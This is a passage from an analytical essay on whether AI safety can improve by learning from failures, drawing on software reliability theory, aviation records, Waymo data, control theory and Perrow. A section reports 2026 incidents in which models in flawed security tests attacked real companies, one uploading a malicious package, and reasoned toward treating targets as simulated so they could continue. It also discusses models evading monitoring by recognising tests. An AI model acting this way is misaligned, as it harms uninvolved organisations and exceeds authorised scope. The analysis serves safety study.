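Suppose a program with 100 faults has run for 100,000 hours. A fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours is almost certainly gone. One that causes a failure every ten million hours is 99% likely to remain, but it adds very little to the failure rate. The kind that adds most causes a failure every 100,000 hours and has a 37% chance of remaining. If all 100 faults were of this kind, the failure rate would be about 0.00037 per hour, or one failure in 2,700 hours.

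The program would have to run for about 37 billion hours, or 4.2 million years, to bring the bound down to aviation's one in a billion per hour. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but not by enough to make the required running time practical. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high, according to Bishop and Bloomfield's figures.

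Running many copies makes each hour of use safer much sooner, because programmers who find a fault in one copy can fix it in all of them. A million copies would accumulate 37 billion hours in a little over four years. This helps an individual user, who cares about the risk per hour, but it doesn't lower the bound on how often something goes wrong somewhere in the fleet. A million copies also add a million hours of exposure every hour, so the number of copies cancels out. After *c* years, the bound for the whole fleet is *N*/(*ec*) failures a year. With 100 faults, that is 3.7 failures a year after ten years.

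The derivation assumes that programmers notice and correct every failure immediately, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that the operating environment stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions do not hold. If a fault has to cause ten failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound is ten times higher. A repair that introduces a new fault does less lasting damage, because the new fault is subject to the same process of failure and correction from the start.

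They also compared the bound with real records. In an experiment with three versions of a program containing 31 distinct faults in total, most times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum. The one large exception came from a faulty correction, and it had little effect on later improvement. Telephone exchanges did better than the bound for much of their history, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, but their reliability dropped when operators installed them at new sites. A refined version of the theory also used the initial failure rate. Starting from about one failure a day, it predicted the improvement to about one a year within a factor of three.

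### New versions and large programs

Every new version of a program can start the process again. Suppose the program that has run for 100,000 hours receives an update with ten new faults. After 100 hours of the new version, those ten faults alone could cause 0.037 failures an hour, a hundred times the bound on the original faults. The new version would have to run for 10,000 hours to bring that rate down to the old program's level.

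If an update with ten new faults arrives every 1,000 hours, the failure rate may never approach zero. When programmers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the long-run failure rate can't exceed the rate at which new faults arrive, which here is one per 100 hours. But it can stay near that level forever if most of the new faults eventually cause failures. To keep lowering the failure rate, the programmers must add fewer faults with each update or update less often.

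Large programs improve slowly even without updates. The chance that any particular fault remains falls exponentially with testing, but an early study of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that the chance of failure fell only as *k*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing and *k* is a constant. At that rate, making failure ten times less likely takes ten times as much testing. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) used mathematics from the physics of heat to explain why.

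Their explanation is that a large program has faults with very different failure rates. Testers quickly find the faults that cause frequent failures and take longer to find the rarer ones. If the density of faults with failure rate *r* is *k*/*r*, adding up their contributions *r* exp(−*rt*) over all values of *r* gives exactly *k*/*t*. Bishop and Bloomfield had shown that, under their assumptions, the failure rate after time *t* is at most *N*/(*et*). Brady and colleagues argued that the failure rate of a large system usually can't fall faster than 1/*t*.

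A program that improves in this way keeps most of its faults. With *k* = 10, a tenfold increase in testing cuts the failure rate by 90% but removes only about 23 faults, even if the program began with thousands. The remaining faults stay hidden until someone uses the program differently. Brady and colleagues recognised this from their own work. When a debugging team was finding little more, it would pass the program to another tester, who often found important bugs quite quickly.

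They applied the same equations to living things, with harmful mutations in place of bugs and natural selection in place of testing. The failure rate levels off at the rate at which new harmful mutations appear, rather than falling to zero, much as it does for constantly updated software. An AI system that its developers keep extending is more like these cases than like a finished program that only receives repairs.

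### The airline record

Airlines provide the strongest evidence that learning from failure can continue for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024).

| Period | Risk of death per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
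| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year and was 39 times lower at the end than at the beginning. Barnett credits new technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, together with extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Air traffic and the computing on board aircraft both grew enormously over the same period, so the table is evidence against the view that a complicated system must become more dangerous as it grows.

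Recent figures are harder to interpret. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) adds 35 deaths on the ground or in other aircraft, which made 2025 the deadliest year in seven. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted only scheduled flights and used a different definition of an accident. It reported 85 accidents, four of them fatal, and 387 deaths among about 5 billion passengers, or roughly one death for every 13 million passengers. One Air India crash at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of those deaths, so one year's total is a poor guide to the trend.

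Longer averages are steadier but show different trends. According to IATA, fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. That is still about three times the rate of one in 16 million that *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives, so the rate depends heavily on the definition and the years chosen. The five-year average for all accidents, however, has stayed near 1.3 per million flights since 2021. This may be partly because IATA counts damage above $1 million as an accident and hasn't adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005. But its measure of the risk to people on board has also barely changed since 2019. With so few fatal accidents a year, it could take several more years to distinguish a real levelling-off from bad luck.

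No full count of fatal aviation accidents in 2026 exists yet. *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (Angel, 2026) listed 15 fatal accidents and 49 deaths up to 17 June, only one of them on a commercial aircraft by its count. The list can't be used to calculate a rate or to compare 2026 with 2025, because it mixes airliners with small private planes and helicopters, gives no number of flights, and omits a turboprop that crashed in Indonesia in January, killing all ten people aboard.

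The improvement has also been uneven. MIT News reports that in 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records faced 36.5 times the risk per boarding of those in the safest group. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that commercial air transport accounted for only four of that year's deaths and non-commercial flying for 109. We can't calculate rates from these figures without the number of flights, but they are a reminder that the airline record belongs to a particular set of institutions, not to aircraft in general.

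The long fall in risk also does not reflect the wider effects of flying that Petillo described. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that Covid-19 infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they use machine learning in a changing environment. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars had driven those miles without a human at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports to the US road-safety regulator and matched the human figures to the same kinds of vehicle, road and location.

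Waymo's cars had lower rates of crashes involving injuries, suspected serious injuries and airbag deployments than human drivers did. For collisions with other vehicles at intersections, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate with an airbag deployment was 91% lower (76% to 98%). The cars were not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types of crash.

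These differences are too large for chance to be a good explanation, but the comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers work for Waymo. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is not the same as beating a sober driver in a new car. The mileage also combines successive versions of the software, so the average could stay good for a while after a bad update. On the other hand, people often don't report minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

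The study did not compare deaths because it covered too few miles. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as deadly would have had a 54% chance of causing none. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough only if there were no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

### Surviving the first failure

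Fixing faults limits how many failures a system has, but it can't prevent the first failure from each fault, because people find the fault through that failure. A program with 100 faults can fail up to 100 times even if programmers correct each fault perfectly after its first failure. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 1%, each of those failures could have, on average, no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic.

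People can learn from even the worst plane crash, and after some frightening failures, such as the loss of a Boeing door plug in flight, everyone on board survived. People can also learn from the great majority of AI failures. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds the shop doesn't offer, the shop can pay the customers and correct the chatbot. But if people fail to control a very powerful system, they might not get a second attempt.

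The optimists therefore have to show that less serious failures would give enough warning.

### Warnings from minor failures

Airlines receive many warnings. Most accidents in 2025 killed nobody, and airlines also share reports of incidents that caused no damage. According to IATA, reports of false satellite-navigation signals, which can make an aircraft's instruments show the wrong position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Backup systems kept the flights safe, and the reports gave governments a reason to act before the problem brought down an airliner.

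AI developers can reply, with good reason, that they have even more failures to learn from. A popular model handles so many requests that an error too rare for any test may appear within days, usually during an unimportant task. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and one in 1,000 failures from each fault is catastrophic. If developers always remove a fault after its first failure, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10%. If only one failure in a million is catastrophic, it is 0.01%. Diagnosis matters as much as frequency, however. If each fault has to fail ten times before developers understand it, those chances rise to 63% and 0.1%.

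The calculation works only if minor and catastrophic failures have the same causes, and in aviation they often don't. The most common accidents in 2025 included aircraft scraping their tails on the runway and trouble with landing gear. Even a large number of these accidents would teach pilots little about how to avoid flying into mountains. ICAO concentrates on five kinds of accident, such as mid-air collisions and functioning aircraft flying into the ground, because those kinds have historically killed the most people. The industry learned much of what it knows about its deadliest kinds of accident from accidents that killed people.

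For some AI risks, small failures give good warning of serious ones. A coding agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file, for example, shows its developers that it might one day delete an important database. Small failures give much weaker warning about a system that behaves well until it has a rare chance to escape its monitoring. Such a system might make a million harmless mistakes unrelated to that behaviour, and if it can recognise a test, even a deliberate search may not find the fault. Developers could also make matters worse by training the model against every visible sign of trouble, because this might remove the signs and leave the cause.

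### Finding and correcting the cause

An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires governments to investigate airline accidents, but IATA found that only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. Completion rates ranged from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Africa also has the highest accident rate, but the quality of investigation can't fully explain the differences between regions, because the Commonwealth has the best completion rate and about twice Europe's accident rate. Runways, training, and the age and type of aircraft also matter.

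Experts may classify the same crash differently even when they have the wreckage and flight recorders. For 2025, IATA recorded no accidents from loss of control in flight, whereas ICAO attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control.

Unlike crash investigators, AI developers can rerun a failure thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, if they have kept the model and a full record of its inputs. But they may not publish what they find. No treaty obliges governments to investigate AI failures, as the Chicago Convention does for air crashes, and a company that keeps its findings secret leaves its competitors to discover the same fault themselves.

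A harder problem is that a neural network may not have a fault that anyone can remove. Undesirable behaviour in a language model can depend on billions of learned numbers rather than one bad line of code. Developers usually respond by training the model on better examples, which may correct the cases they tried but miss others with the same cause. This also makes it unclear what value *N* should have. Bishop and Bloomfield considered the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction would not reduce the failure rate at all. AI models are not that bad, since training does remove many kinds of error. But the guarantee depends on a finite list of faults, and nobody has one for a large model.

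### Changing the design and the task

An airliner's design changes slowly, so a fleet can fly millions of hours before the design is much different. AI developers can retrain a model and replace every copy in days. Optimists see this speed as an advantage, and it is one when the fault is already known. An airline might wait months for a replacement part, while an AI developer can correct the fault for every user within days.

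But retraining rarely repairs just one part of a system. It can change behaviour unrelated to the failure that prompted it, which violates the assumption that removing a fault leaves the rest alone. If each retraining adds as many faults as it removes, retraining twice as often will not make the system safer. Developers can guard against this by repeating old tests on every new version, as Brady and colleagues noted that software companies were already doing in the 1990s, but this works only for situations the tests cover. For other situations, a company that wants credit for a long safe record has to show how much of the system has stayed the same since that record was set.

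Whether the task stays the same matters as much as the design. Flying an airliner between airports is difficult, but the job is much the same every day. Bishop and Bloomfield imagined a program with several separate modes of use, each with its own share of the faults. When people start using a new mode, the failure rate can jump, because the program is effectively untested there, however long it has run in the others. Once people have spent enough time in every mode, the original bound applies again.

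If 100 faults are divided equally among ten modes, 10,000 hours in each mode gives the same bound as 100,000 hours in a single mode, about 0.00037 failures an hour. So variety delays reliability growth but does not prevent it, as long as the number of modes is finite. A driverless taxi that stays in a few cities may come close to meeting that condition. A general-purpose AI agent does not, because its users keep inventing new jobs for it, and each more capable version can attempt some jobs that no earlier version could, so there are no earlier failures at those jobs to learn from.

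## Checking whether good behaviour carries over to new environments

A system's failure rate depends on its environment, so it can change when people give the system new jobs, even if the system itself stays the same. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption on the motorway is a poor guide to its consumption in city traffic.

### One system with two failure rates

Suppose an AI system fails in 0.01% of ordinary cases and 5% of unusual ones. If a share *u* of its cases is unusual, its overall failure rate is

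(1 − *u*) × 0.01% + *u* × 5%

When 0.1% of cases are unusual, the failure rate is about 0.015%, or one failure in 6,700 cases. When 10% are unusual, it is about 0.5%, or one in 200, a 34-fold increase with the same software.

A developer who tests the system on 1,000 random cases from the first environment will include about one unusual case, and has an 86% chance of seeing no failures. If there are none, the developer can conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that environment is below 0.3%. That conclusion is correct, but the failure rate in the second environment is above 0.3%.

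Testing each kind of case separately works better. If the system fails on 5% of unusual cases, testing 60 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A random sample from the first environment would need about 60,000 cases to include 60 unusual ones. The developer can then put the two measured failure rates into the formula, along with the likely share of unusual cases in the new environment.

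This calculation requires a way to tell the kinds apart and assumes that the failure rate within each kind stays the same. "Unusual" is a loose label, and the unusual cases in a hospital may be nothing like those in an office. Hostile users are a further problem because they can send only the cases that cause failures. Robustness scores for AI agents partly address these problems by measuring how performance changes when testers vary the conditions.

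After release, operators can track how many cases are unusual as well as how many fail. If the system handles 10,000 cases a day and the unusual share rises from 0.1% to 1%, unusual cases rise from about 10 a day to 100, while failures rise from 1.5 to 6. The rise in unusual cases is much easier to notice, at least for the kinds that somebody thought to count.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

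How much of an environment can a controller cope with? W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, gave a general limit in 1956. The law of requisite variety can be written as

uncertainty left in outcomes ≥ uncertainty in disturbances − variety of the controller's responses

with each quantity in bits. A set of *n* equally likely possibilities has log₂ *n* bits, so eight possibilities have three bits and four have two. In this form, the law assumes that a single response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome.

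Suppose a load weighing a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, each equally likely, is placed on one pan of a balance. The controller sees the load and must put one of four counterweights on the other pan. The disturbance (the load) has three bits of uncertainty and the response (the counterweight) can remove at most two, so at least one bit remains and there must be at least two different outcomes. Counterweights of 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilograms achieve this minimum, because the controller can balance every even load exactly and match every odd load with a counterweight one kilogram heavier.

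A cleverer controller can't do better with the same counterweights. Each one balances only one load, so at most four of the eight loads can end up level. This limit qualifies the commenter's 2024 claim that a superintelligence should find control easier than people do. Intelligence helps a controller choose well among its responses and may help it invent new ones, but once it chooses perfectly, only new responses can improve its control.

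One way around the limit is to group disturbances that don't need different treatment. If a one-kilogram imbalance is harmless, the eight loads form four pairs and four counterweights are enough. A thermostat similarly responds to a draught, an open window and a cold night by turning on the heating. Only a few of the enormous number of things that could happen to a house need different responses from the heating.

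The other way is to restrict the environment. If somebody keeps odd loads off the balance, four loads remain and the controller can level them all. A driverless taxi benefits in the same way when it stays on mapped streets and stops running in heavy snow. We can rely on grouping only if we know that the differences it ignores are harmless, and on a restriction only if we know that it is in force.

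Chin and colleagues add that a controller needs enough effective variety, meaning the responses it will actually use, not all those it is physically capable of. A powerful heating system won't help in a blizzard if it is configured never to run at full power, or if it checks the temperature only once a year. They argue that no real system has enough variety for every possible disturbance, and that a system with enough today may not have enough later, because norms and knowledge change and an AI system may itself help to change them.

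They also describe a trade-off, since rules that keep part of a system under control usually limit how it can respond. An AI agent that needs a person's approval for every action is less likely to wreck a company's network, but it can't shut out an intruder while that person is asleep.

Ashby's law limits how many outcomes a controller can rule out, but it doesn't determine how bad the remaining ones are. In the balance example, the remaining outcomes were that the pans were level or one kilogram apart. The world has more variety than any controller, but a sceptic who uses the law to argue that catastrophe is inevitable still needs a separate reason to think the remaining outcomes include one.

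### Controllers that adapt

If the environment keeps changing, engineers can let the controller adjust its own settings. They began trying this with fast aircraft in the 1950s, because moving the tail has a large effect in thick air and almost none at the edge of space. A controller with fixed settings would be too weak at high altitude or too strong at low altitude.

One of the three X-15 research rocket planes used by NASA and the US Air Force had an adaptive flight-control system called the MH-96. It kept its gain, the strength of its response to an error, as high as it could, and lowered it when a small oscillation began. The aircraft flew more than sixty times with this system. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls during a climb to about 81 kilometres. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.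 The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin into a dive, but the controller had begun a sustained oscillation and did not reduce its gain properly as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

The investigators attributed the original loss of control mainly to Adams, who was probably distracted, misread an instrument and may have had vertigo. So it would be wrong to say that the adaptive controller caused the spin. But the controller probably took away a good chance of recovery, in a combination of conditions far from those of the earlier flights.

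*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) also describes a stranger way that adaptive controllers failed, called bursting. The controllers worked as expected for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then became stable again. A lack of information during the long period before the oscillation caused the failure.

For example, suppose a controller models a machine's output *y* as *au* + *b*, where *u* is the input, and estimates *a* and *b* as it runs. The true values are 2 and 3. While the machine runs steadily with *u* = 1, the output is always 5, so any two numbers that add up to 5 fit the data. Measurement noise can slowly push the estimates to *a* = −1 and *b* = 6 without causing any visible error. The controller then treats raising *u* as a way to lower *y*, when it actually raises *y*. When a disturbance comes, the controller adjusts *u* in the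 wrong direction and the error grows, until the large swings provide enough information to recover the true values. Once the machine is running steadily again, the estimates can start drifting again.

The long period without trouble, which would normally be reassuring, helped to cause this failure. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that added complexity tends to increase risk. Bursting is a fair example of a new failure introduced by a more complicated design, since an ordinary thermostat has no estimates that could drift. The example doesn't show whether the added risk outweighs the failures that adaptation prevents.

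In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues found a more basic weakness. Other researchers had proved that adaptive controllers would stay stable if the machine had the mathematical form the designer assumed. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a very simple machine with an extra response that the controller's model left out. This response died away about fifteen times faster than the main one, so an engineer might reasonably have ignored it. But at about 2.6 cycles per second, it added enough delay that a push one way moved the machine the other way. Commands containing that frequency could make the controller unstable. A persistent disturbance could also do so, after a period in which the system seemed to be working.

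Engineers developed several remedies. A controller can stop learning when the error is too small to distinguish from noise. It can keep its estimates within fixed limits, or let them drift back towards values the designer trusts. Operators can also deliberately vary the input slightly so that the controller always has something to learn from. With these changes, engineers could prove that errors would stay within bounds even though the model was incomplete, if the disturbances and the missing responses were not too large. They still had to know roughly how much the things they had left out could matter.

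### What a model leaves out

Landry argues that no controller can know it has modelled everything relevant. A control model has to leave something out, and the people who decide what to omit can use only what they know at the time. They can check that decision only with a broader model, which also leaves things out. Adding another layer of control has the same problem.

Landry separates this problem from the problem of making a model accurate. A model of an aircraft's structure could be right in every detail and still omit the state of mind of the people who assemble the aircraft. Landry imagines that the Boeing door plug came loose because one worker got a text message at the wrong moment and another, after an argument at home, forgot to inspect the bolts. The details about the workers are guesses, but missing bolts were the cause. Landry also claims that superintelligence differs from earlier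 engineering problems, in which learning more made control easier. Because the AI is learning too, people can never assume that the number of relevant unknown factors will fall.

The argument rules out certainty and shows why a system can pass many tests without facing the one that mattered. But control may still work, because people can often control something without a complete model of it. A lift engineer doesn't know who will step into the lift or why it might one day be overloaded, so the engineer uses cables that can hold about ten times the rated load. This protects against causes that nobody imagined, as long as they act by increasing the tension in the cable, because the engineer knows roughly how much tension will break it.

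A safety margin doesn't protect against a cause of failure that bypasses it. For example, thicker metal would not have held the door plug in place without its bolts. For AI models, nobody has found a quantity that, like tension in a cable, reliably rises as a model gets closer to a catastrophic action, regardless of why it is getting closer. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are the closest so far, but forecasts based on them can miss rare kinds of input.

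Restricting use is a better reply. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "fully controllable, explainable and safe". The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a tester can check them all. Yampolskiy concentrates on the opposite extreme, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people will eventually have to deal with it, and he leaves easier cases to future work. Most systems people have to judge today are somewhere in between.

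Yampolskiy also writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where existential harm is possible. That seems too strong, because a system with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe is much safer than one with a 10% chance, even if neither is safe enough.

In the cases between these extremes, people can limit what a system can reach and then work out the worst it could do within those limits, without having to predict why it might misbehave. A model running on a computer with no connection to anything else can't break into a company's database, whatever causes it to try. This reasoning holds only if the testers are right that the computer has no connection.

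### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, had built the tests as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional setting and find a hidden piece of information.

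In the first case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. It later found a seventh in records its first search had missed.

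In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's staff normally check for such matches, but this site was little known and they missed it. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses for the fictional target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a few, a model targeted the real site instead.

The same fault affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had also been told there was no internet access, and mistook a real website for part of the simulation. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had accidentally put Meta's model online. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

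Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that this test also used a fictional company with a real company's name and had unintended internet access. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google says that the model thought the sites were authorised targets, that it did no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

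### How the models treated the evidence

Anthropic at first reached a similar conclusion, judging the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had acted on false information they were given. But the models had plenty of evidence from the real internet that the information was false, and they handled that evidence in different ways.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable, and continued the attack in all four runs. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. Later it found that a computer it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

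Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Its written reasoning included a statement that this would be wrong on the real internet, followed by an argument that the setting must be a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The model's training data probably came mostly from earlier years, which would explain why its reasoning treated a correct date as evidence of a simulation.

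In September, Anthropic revised its verdict in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points during the incident, changing the evidence each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system.

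Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when it might do harm. In Chin and colleagues' terms, stopping was part of the models' intrinsic variety but not reliably of their effective variety. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

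These findings are a reason for caution about Google's verdict. Gemini stopped, which fits with an honest mistake about its targets. But Anthropic's research model also stopped, and when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is further evidence that false information was only part of the problem. AISI gave models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and nobody told them that they were offline. The prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and some systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI it did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security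 efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was one of the models involved.

### Training and testing in simulations

Developers train models largely in simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain, although it could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If 999 of every 1,000 training environments are simulated, and a model then encounters evidence that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that the internet is real are still only 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.

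Relying on those odds would help the model in training but lead it to serious mistakes elsewhere. Even so, a 1% chance of attacking a real company should be enough to make it stop. Training in simulations may fail to teach that caution, for a reason similar to the one that causes bursting. If "this is only a simulation" is always true in training, then training provides little information about what the model would do when it is false.

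Anthropic's checks before release had missed the danger. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic later built a simulation of those conditions and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

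The original six runs among 141,006 are about one in 23,500. That figure covers several models and many exercises, so it isn't directly comparable with 82%, but the contrast resembles the worked example of ordinary and unusual cases. The average was very low even though one model usually behaved badly under a certain combination of conditions. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so nobody can yet use the 82% in the formula to calculate a failure rate for customers.

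The 82% is also uncertain. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the figure. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake, so some of the harmful actions may reflect a justified belief that nobody would get hurt. A simulation can't fully reproduce the case in which a model wrongly thinks it is in a simulation. On the other hand, a model that suspects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere.

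The environment around a test needs checking too. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. This supports restricted use as a safeguard, as long as someone verifies the restriction. Irregular now recommends rechecking each exercise before every run, because people keep registering new websites, and a company name that was fictional when the testers chose it may belong to a real business a few months later.

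## Judging how complexity produces accidents

The 2026 security tests reached real companies because small mistakes combined. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) is the best-known attempt to explain why small mistakes become disasters in some systems but not others.

Perrow, an American sociologist, thought two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. One is a kind of complexity in which parts can affect each other in ways no operator can immediately foresee. The other is tight coupling, which leaves people too little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take the class if a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly affect each other in a predictable order. A nuclear power station has both properties.

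### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Workers had been trying to clear a blocked filter, and water had probably got into an air line that controlled some valves. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, and the automatic controls shut down the reactor eight seconds into the accident.

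The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant poured out. A light on the control panel went off, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open. Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water. Steam was forming elsewhere in the reactor's cooling loop and pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank connected to the loop. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising and wrongly concluded that the loop was too full. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

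The coupling was tight because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the operators couldn't pause and think. But they had two hours, and closing one valve early on would have saved the core. Their main problem was that they misunderstood what was happening.

The accident was also more foreseeable than Perrow's theory suggests. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency flow. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors asked it to warn other operators, but the company never did. So people had already discovered the dangerous interaction through a minor incident, as the optimists would hope, but failed to pass on what they knew.

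### What "normal" means

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because their possibility is inherent in a system's design, not because they happen often. He compared them to dying, which is normal for people although each of us does it only once. A normal accident might therefore come after ten years or ten thousand. Sceptics about AI who cite Perrow have good support for the claim that an accident is possible, but they need a failure rate from another source to say anything about the next few hundred years.

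A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If one pair in 10,000 has a dangerous interaction that nobody has noticed, a system of 100 parts contains an average of about 0.5 such interactions, while a system of 1,000 parts contains about 50.

Engineers can cut these numbers by isolating parts from each other. Dividing the 1,000 parts into 100 sealed modules of ten leaves 45 pairs inside each module, or 4,500 in all. If each module can affect the others only through a single controlled connection, there are another 4,950 pairs of modules. The total is 9,450, less than 2% of the original number, and the expected number of dangerous interactions falls from 50 to about one.

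The calculation assumes that the isolation is real, but parts can affect each other in ways that don't appear on any diagram. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

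Perrow used cases like this to argue that adding safety devices to a complex system makes it more complex, and so makes accidents more likely. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. Dulac and colleagues accept the examples but think his conclusion is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only remedy he considers. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary parts, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. These changes often make a system simpler. Some precautions, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident.

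### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, a group of researchers in California, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They called these "high-reliability organisations", and their examples included air traffic control, an electricity grid and US Navy aircraft carriers. The psychologist Karl Weick developed similar ideas.

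In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed on two aircraft carriers that, despite the Navy's strict hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights immediately on seeing a danger. Nobody punished a sailor who turned out to be wrong. This was a practical answer to a dilemma that Perrow had identified. *Machine Failing*, a later article on military accidents, explains that tight coupling calls for central command because trouble spreads quickly, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

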